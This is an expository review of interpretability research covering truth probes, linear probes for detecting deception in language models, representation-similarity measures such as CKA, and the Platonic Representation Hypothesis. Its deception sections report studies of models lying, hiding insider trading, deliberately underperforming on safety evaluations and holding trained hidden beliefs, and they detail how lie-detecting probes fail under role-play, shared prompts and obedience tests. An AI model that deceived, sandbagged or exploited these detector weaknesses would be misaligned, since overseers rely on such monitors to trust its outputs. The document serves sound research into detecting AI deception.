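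The statements also contained no negations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report that when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a dataset of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This happened even when the classifier's training included some other negated sentences.

### Searching for truth without labels

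People can label only statements they know to be true or false, which limits what they can learn from a model that contains information they lack. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

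They answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

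[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also score zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises uncertain answers. If the probe gives 0.9 to one version and 0.2 to the other, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to both, they are 0 and 0.25.

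Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should stay accurate in this way when a model's outputs become less accurate. However, this evidence comes from a single model, since the prompt did not mislead most of the others.

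### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question has the property, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and otherwise the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

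In one experiment, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy dropped to 50% for CCS and for two standard clustering methods. The clustering methods mostly separated the prompts by their last word instead, and CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random seed.

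In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes' predictions then matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so tracking her opinion would help the model predict the next word. That makes the result worrying for lie detection, because a probe that finds a character's opinion may not find what the model would otherwise treat as true.

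The activations still separated positive reviews from negative ones, but less prominently than they separated Alice's opinions. CCS therefore seems to find whichever difference stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons (2023), who observed that taking the direction along which the pairs differ most works about 97% to 98% as well as CCS, so the consistency loss contributed little.

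### Separating truth from association

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to using labels but chose the statements more carefully. Simple affirmative sentences that are true tend to contain words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". For statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text. When they added "not" to every statement, the correlation became −0.63.

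As a toy example, suppose the activation for a statement about a city and a country contains two numbers. The first represents how closely the city and country are associated, and the second represents whether the statement is true.

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−1, 1) |

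Subtracting the false affirmative statement from the true one gives the direction (2, 2). Both negated statements score 0 along it, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can do no better than chance on negated ones. The same subtraction for the negated statements gives (−2, 2), which is perpendicular to the first direction. Averaging the two directions cancels the association and leaves (0, 2).

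At layer 12 of Llama-2-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly perpendicular, but they lined up in later layers. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the 13B model had opposite truth directions, while the 70B model had one direction for both. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models develop a more general representation of truth as they get bigger. They also edited the activations, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

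*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed a related fix. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), the method uses one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Without the second direction, a probe can confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity.

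### When does a state count as a belief?

Even a good truth probe might be detecting something other than what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and Marks and Tegmark's probe meets some better than others.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about things the model should know. The probe does well on this requirement because Marks and Tegmark chose simple facts that the models were very likely to have learned. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, and in any dataset of such facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

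Coherence requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when someone rephrases a statement. A probe trained on statements and their negations has some coherence by design, but much less than Herrmann and Levinstein require, because a belief-like state should also be consistent for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects. The main direction for the city statements also separated true from false in several other datasets, including some with quite varied statements. Herrmann and Levinstein still count the perpendicular directions as weak evidence against uniformity.

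The use criterion requires the model to act on the state as it would on a belief. Editing the activations changed whether the model labelled a statement true or false, which is good evidence of use in that one task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test, in which a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain should change its advice if someone edits its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood.

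### From truth to deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect intent instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how their main probe works. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, followed both instructions with the same factual statement, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. Because both conditions contained the same statements, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting falsehood. The team also left out the last five tokens of each statement, which often settle whether it is true.

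Despite this simple training, the probe worked well in more complicated situations, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. But it also flagged some honest answers, and later work found that similar probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy (2024), cited by Natarajan and colleagues, analyzed classifiers built from similar instructions and concluded that they mainly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

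Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on questions from MASK, where the situation pressures the model to misstate facts it can otherwise state correctly. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

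### Do different lies need different probes?

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and forgery, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, while picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797. Choosing probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if the differences between them were noise, so the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe was best again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so many of the differences are real.

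It is less clear whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance. On artificial datasets written for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for only 8 of the 16 kinds. Several probes also gave very similar scores, which suggests they share a few underlying directions.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent. But the statements are the same in both conditions, so they have little influence on a probe's direction, whatever the probe detects. The result could also mean that the direction depends on the wording of the instructions, as Noël found for evaluation awareness.

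Moustafa and colleagues varied the type of lie used to train probes. They trained the probes on DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. No single type of lie was the best training data in every test, and mixing all three was never the best option. The table shows how well a linear probe trained on DolusChat performed using activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

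| What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it has to convince the user | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.56 |
| The answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

On the last dataset, the probe rates a random honest answer as more deceptive than a random lie 87% of the time. Reversing the probe would fix this but ruin its performance on the first dataset. The activations contain the relevant information, since a probe trained on part of the last dataset scored 0.95 on the rest. The reversal may be because lying resembles good behaviour here. When the model lies, it tells someone who may be planning harm that it doesn't know how to help, whereas to answer honestly it has to admit to dangerous knowledge.

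### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They wrote prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions both in character and as the usual helpful assistant, giving 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered incorrectly.

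At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after that prompt. For example, after "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", one answer to a question about the Moon landing says that it was real, and the other says that the government faked it.

They suspected that some probes were detecting obedience, so they built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which uses the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]". In a second test, the false answer is more probable than the true one, and in a third, it matches a character's private belief.

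The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive cases.

| What the probe learned to tell apart | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
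| Honest and deceptive answers, read from the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work until both answers followed the same prompt. Two of the probes in the table then scored below chance, including the one based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honest and dishonest instructions. The first row uses Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and translations. Its low scores are evidence against uniformity, although the second row shows that much of the problem was the chat format.

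Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three extra tests. Only one, which came from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", did well on obedience, with a score of 0.956. But it scored 0.196 on the role-play answers with separate prompts and 0.000 when false answers matched a character's belief.

The new probe was trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. In those questions the true answer differs from the obedient one, so the perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. The role-play scores are more impressive, since those characters were not in the training data. But the three extra tests cannot cover everything that might mislead a probe. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

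Whether the earlier probes failed also depends on what they were supposed to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs as a lie, even if a user requested the role-play, because users see the same false content either way. A probe for intent to deceive arguably shouldn't react to a model playing a flat-earther on request, so it should score about 0.5 when both answers follow the same prompt. The 0.438 for the honest and dishonest instructions is close to that. The score of 0.328 is harder to explain this way, because it means the probe tended to rate true answers as lies. Like the Boeing example, this suggests some probes react to a model stepping out of its role.

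The study also doesn't show whether the new probe detects falsehood or disbelief. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so every false answer was also one that the assistant would normally reject. To separate the two, they would need questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken.

### Choosing which directions to use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted which parts of the activation a probe could use, rather than changing the training examples. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other datasets. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

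They then found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, and searched among them for a small set that transferred well to the new datasets. A probe using 13 to 15 of these directions reached about 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on underperformance. The probe's weights still came only from role-play, but the search used labelled examples from the new datasets. A developer facing a new kind of deception would not have such examples.

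To avoid needing those labels, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction, based on the training examples at its two ends, and to rate how likely it was to generalise. A probe using the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the search. On underperformance it scored 0.662, closing only 25%. These results come from one model and one training set, but they are promising and suggest that ordinary probes give too much weight to details of their training examples. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the chosen directions affect what the model does.

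### Why real lies are hard to label

A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, so to label it a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believed. They usually get this by asking the same question in a neutral setting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that counts a reply from Liars' Bench as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

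Instructing a model to deceive makes the label fairly reliable, but the probe may then respond to the instruction rather than the lie. Without the instruction, the label is less certain, because a model that gives two different answers may have lied, may be unsure, or may have taken on a different role in response to the second prompt.

Researchers can also use the text alone to judge whether a reply is a lie. Yoo and Skapars used datasets in which another language model, GPT-4o, had labelled the replies, and they removed those it labelled ambiguous. Removing these replies leaves out the hardest cases, and a lie that GPT-4o could not recognise would count as honest.

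Researchers can also train models to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduces 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, which also carried over to tasks outside their training. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including their own "Did you lie?" probe. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 models trained to lie, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

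The fourth detector, a language model that read the liars' reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). But the comparison favours this detector, as Cooney and colleagues point out, because the study used the same written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Checking labels this way excludes lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning, which are the lies that probes would be most valuable for catching.

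## When do two models represent things in the same way?

A probe usually works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Its first weight multiplies the first number in an activation, and there is no reason to expect that number to carry the same information in another model. This is true even of two networks with the same architecture trained from different seeds, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network does. Activations can also differ in length between models. Llama-2-7B's have 4,096 numbers, far more than BERT's.

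Researchers who want to compare two networks therefore compare relations between inputs. They run both networks on the same n inputs and, within each network, subtract the average activation. They then multiply every pair of activations together, number by number, and add up the products. This gives each network an n × n grid of similarities, K for one and L for the other, and the two grids have the same size whatever the length of the activations. CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2019, measures how well the grids match:

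CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Suppose three networks process three words, and the average activation in each is already zero.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| puppy | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| car | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

In network A, "dog" and "puppy" have a similarity of 0, and each has a similarity of −2 with "car". The similarities of "dog", "puppy" and "car" with themselves are 2, 2 and 4. Network B has different activations but the same similarities, so its CKA with A is 1. Network C has A's similarities with "puppy" and "car" swapped. If we write each network's similarities as a three-by-three grid, multiply each entry in A's grid by the matching entry in C's, and add the products, we get 28. The squares of the entries in each grid add up to 40, so the CKA between A and C is 28/40, or 0.7.

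Networks A and C disagree about which word is the odd one out, even though their score of 0.7 seems high. If we shuffled the words in C at random, "car" would become the odd one out a third of the time, for a score of 1, and the score would otherwise be 0.7. The average would be 0.8, so A and C are less alike than we would expect by chance.

### High scores from noise

The similarity of each word with itself contributes 20 of the 28 in the numerator. Every input resembles itself in any network, and this shared self-similarity can dominate the score when there are few inputs and the activations are long.

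Suppose the activations in both networks are independent random numbers, with d numbers for each of n inputs, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An input's similarity with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Its similarity with another input is a sum of d random products, which averages 0 but has an average square of d. In the numerator the products for different inputs cancel out, and the n self-similarities contribute about nd². Each sum of squares in the denominator has about n(d² + 2d) from the self-similarities and n(n − 1)d from everything else. Dividing gives

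CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n(n + 1)d) = d / (d + n + 1).

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, pure noise scores about 0.80. Lowering that to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) generalizes this approximation to networks of different widths.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance scores are usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average score over all ways of shuffling the inputs. It is √(P_K × P_L)/(n − 1), where P_K and P_L are the effective dimensions of the two networks. A network's effective dimension is the square of the sum of its self-similarities, divided by the sum of all its squared similarities. For network A this is 8²/40 = 1.6, and C has the same value, so the average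 score is 1.6/2 = 0.8, as before.

The bias also inflates the score when two networks really are similar. If they share a signal that should give a CKA of 0.25, widening them while keeping the same inputs pushes the score towards 1.

The debiased version of CKA leaves out the self-similarities. It uses the grids from before the averages were subtracted and replaces each sum of products with

U(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

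where Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ count as zero whenever i = j, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the totals of row i. The second and third terms do the job of subtracting the averages without letting the self-similarities back in. Debiased CKA is U(K, L)/√(U(K, K) × U(L, L)). It needs at least four inputs, averages about zero for unrelated networks and can be slightly negative.

Kornblith and colleagues added this correction to an updated version of their paper, but publications have kept using the uncorrected score. Murphy and colleagues used the uncorrected score to compare image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. The score was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. For one type of recording, MEG, shuffling which recording belonged to which picture did not change the score. The corrected score, debiased CKA, was zero for random and shuffled data, and it was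 positive, though small, only for fMRI scans matched to the right pictures.

### Similar pictures, similar activations

Debiasing doesn't help if two networks produce similar patterns only because they received the same inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled two copies of an image network, ResNet-18, by adding different random noise to every weight. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version trained further on similar pictures should resemble each other, but they scored lower, at 0.95.

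Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of any network, trained or not. Cui and colleagues therefore computed a third grid, K⁰, from the pixels themselves and subtracted as much of it as a regression could explain:

corrected K = K − αK⁰,

with α chosen to make what remains as small as possible. They did the same for the other network and then calculated CKA. The scrambled pair fell to 0.43 and the related pair to 0.72, which is the right order. (They used the uncorrected formula on only 20 pictures, so some of the original 0.99 was probably sample-size bias.)

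In a larger test, the researchers compared pairs of networks trained on different sets of pictures. A similarity score passed for a pair if it rated the two networks as more alike than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA passed for 0% or 28% of pairs, depending on how the researchers had randomised the networks, while the corrected score passed for all of them. From the fifth block on, both versions almost always failed. Subtracting pixel similarity helps in early layers, where pixels matter most, but does little for the later layers that people usually care about.

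### Changes that CKA misses and changes it exaggerates

CKA is one of many similarity measures, and they disagree because each has its own idea of what counts as the same.

| Measure | Two networks are alike if |
|---|---|
| CKA | the similarities between inputs are proportional in both |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and its variants | some linear map turns one set of activations into the other |
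| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | one set of activations nearly matches the other after a rotation |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | both rank pairs of inputs in the same order, from most to least alike |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | each input has the same closest neighbours in both |

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity measures by whether they respond to changes that matter and ignore changes that don't. They deleted principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them) from BERT's last layer, starting with the lowest-ranked. They considered a change detectable once the measured distance between the altered and original activations exceeded the distance between two BERTs with different random seeds.

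CKA did not reach that point until 97% of the components were gone, compared with 85% for the Procrustes distance and 55% for a variant of CCA. With 97% gone, the accuracy of a probe for sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA misses changes outside roughly the top ten components. This happens because CKA is calculated from sums of squared similarities. If activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, the first direction contributes 100 times as much to the similarities and 10,000 times as much to the sums of their squares. A model could probably gain or lose a direction for "this is a test" with little effect on its CKA with other models.

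The CCA variant failed in the opposite way. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples and scored each measure by how well it tracked differences in what the networks could do. The Procrustes distance, an old method that many papers ignore, did consistently well. On one set of examples, which concerned accuracy on unfamiliar data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

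CKA can also change a lot when nothing important has changed. Davari and colleagues, cited by Murphy and colleagues, showed that moving a subset of the activations together changes CKA, and that an attacker can raise or lower the score without altering how the network behaves. In the toy example, suppose the rest of network A uses only the sign of the first number, which separates "car" from the other two words. Moving "car" from (−2, 0) to (−20, 0) then has no effect on A's output. If we also move "puppy" in network C the same way, the CKA between the two networks falls from 0.70 to 0.26.

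Later evaluations have compared many more measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites several of these evaluations, including a benchmark called ReSi, as evidence that different measures can lead to qualitatively different answers to the same question. A claim that two networks are similar is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

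### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on such measures, that capable models are all converging on one representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. On this view, pictures and text are both shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either will recover that world's structure. If this were right, findings about the internals of one model would be much more likely to apply to others.

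Huh and colleagues surveyed earlier reports of networks becoming more alike, then ran their own test with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each captioned picture, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours and the caption's ten nearest neighbours, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. They repeated this for every pair of layers from the two models and reported the best match. The more capable the language model, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, although the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data.

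The overlap was modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran the test with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and found an average overlap of 0.135, or 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 out of ten, so the relationship is clearly real, but two models with identical representations would share all ten. The paper also notes that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA.

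### Shuffling the captions

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that bigger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. Bigger models are wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and the best match tends to score higher when it is chosen from more pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one involves 768 pairs. Under fairly weak assumptions, the expected maximum score from M unrelated pairs can exceed their average by up to order √(log M).

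Their remedy is to break the link between pictures and captions. They shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog, and recompute the score. Each shuffle applies to every layer at once, and the researchers again search all pairs of layers and keep the maximum, so that the baseline includes the same search as the real result. After a few hundred shuffles, they put the real score in with the shuffled ones and find the value τ that marks the top 5%. The calibrated score is

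max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the real score. For example, if a small model scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is 0.20. A larger model that scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.65 gets only 0.14, so the order reverses.

Nearest-neighbour overlap needs much less correction. Its chance score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, regardless of the network's width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

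Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
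| Hundred nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. A version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours showed no agreement beyond chance, so the models do not agree on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the original claim, not a refutation.

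Their description of global convergence, that it "largely disappears", is a bit strong for a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both the global and local measures. However, the evidence that similarity *grows* with capability weakened, and the hypothesis requires that growth.

The drop for debiased CKA is puzzling. Its chance scores average zero and, with 1,024 inputs, typically differ from zero by only about 0.0014, so calibration should subtract very little. Shi and colleagues looked at trends within each family of language models instead of across all of them, and found that calibration changed the trend for debiased CKA by at most 0.06.

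### Has global convergence gone?

Shi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why calibration weakens the trend for ordinary CKA. The layers that match best may not be the ones with the highest chance score. Suppose two models' middle layers have a CKA of 0.50 and a chance score of 0.10, while their last layers have a CKA of 0.45 and a chance score of 0.40. Gröger and colleagues' method compares the highest real score, 0.50, with a threshold of about 0.40, which comes from the last layers, and gives a calibrated score of 0.17. Calibrating the middle layers alone would give 0.44. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the highest real score, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

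They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and model size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance score grew at least as fast as the real one. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. That seems right, because Gröger and colleagues showed that a rise in uncorrected CKA is poor evidence of convergence, and the calibrated trend depends too much on how one searches the layers to be strong evidence against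 it.

The trends are fragile in other ways. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so no trend in them could be statistically significant. Preprocessing matters even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the activations before rescaling them. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 with rescaling alone. So the neighbour trend, which calibration left intact, can reverse because of a choice that few readers would notice.

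You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to Gröger and colleagues' conclusion on different grounds. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally grew with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. On their account, models converge on which inputs are related, at every scale, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

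However, the shortest tree partly reflects local structure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The tree's other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but it is unclear whether they match more often in larger models.

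### How near is a neighbour?

Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles. Two models could share these neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in a vision model, and captions about the same make of car in a language model.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the drop isn't just a result of the task getting harder. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language models stayed roughly constant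 as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, the trend with capability disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours but came back for the nearest 1%.

Shi and colleagues found a similar drop in a different set of pictures and attribute it at least partly to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a bigger collection. This explanation is fair, but it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' claim that vision and language models agree at a coarse scale and not at a fine one. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is also agreement about fairly broad categories.

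Huh and colleagues had anticipated the defence that a picture and its caption contain different information, which limits how closely any two models of them can agree. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, agreement did improve, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models had reached 83% to 92% of its level between pairs of vision models, while RSA, which takes the whole ordering of similarities into account, had reached only 51% to 58%. As Ding and colleagues' results would suggest, CKA gave the higher figures because it depends mostly on a few large directions.

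The trend has also not continued as expected in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the models in the original study predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing their average. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still predicted similarity somewhat (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). The study kept the vision models fixed, so the trend might return with better vision models.

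Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects to inferring from convergence between models that they all represent a single reality. Models trained on pictures and captions that people put online may all group dogs with puppies because the two are alike in the world or because people describe them as alike. A higher agreement score would not distinguish these explanations.

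## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own concepts?

Probes and contrasting prompts can find only properties that a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into thousands of latents without a researcher choosing the properties in advance, and many researchers hoped that these latents would be the concepts the model itself uses.

### More concepts than dimensions

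Researchers at Anthropic (2022) observed that it would be convenient if each neuron responded to one recognisable feature of the input, but that this seemed rare in large language models. (A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in the blocks that expand an activation and compress it again, like the block in GPT-2 where patching gave misleading results.) The leading explanation has been superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Each activation x is then a sum

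x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one input.

For example, an activation with two numbers has room for three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the three concepts score 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that ignores negative scores will correctly detect only the first concept. But if the first concept has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), the second concept scores about 0, and the network fails to detect it. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. An activation with thousands of dimensions has much more room, since random directions are almost perpendicular.

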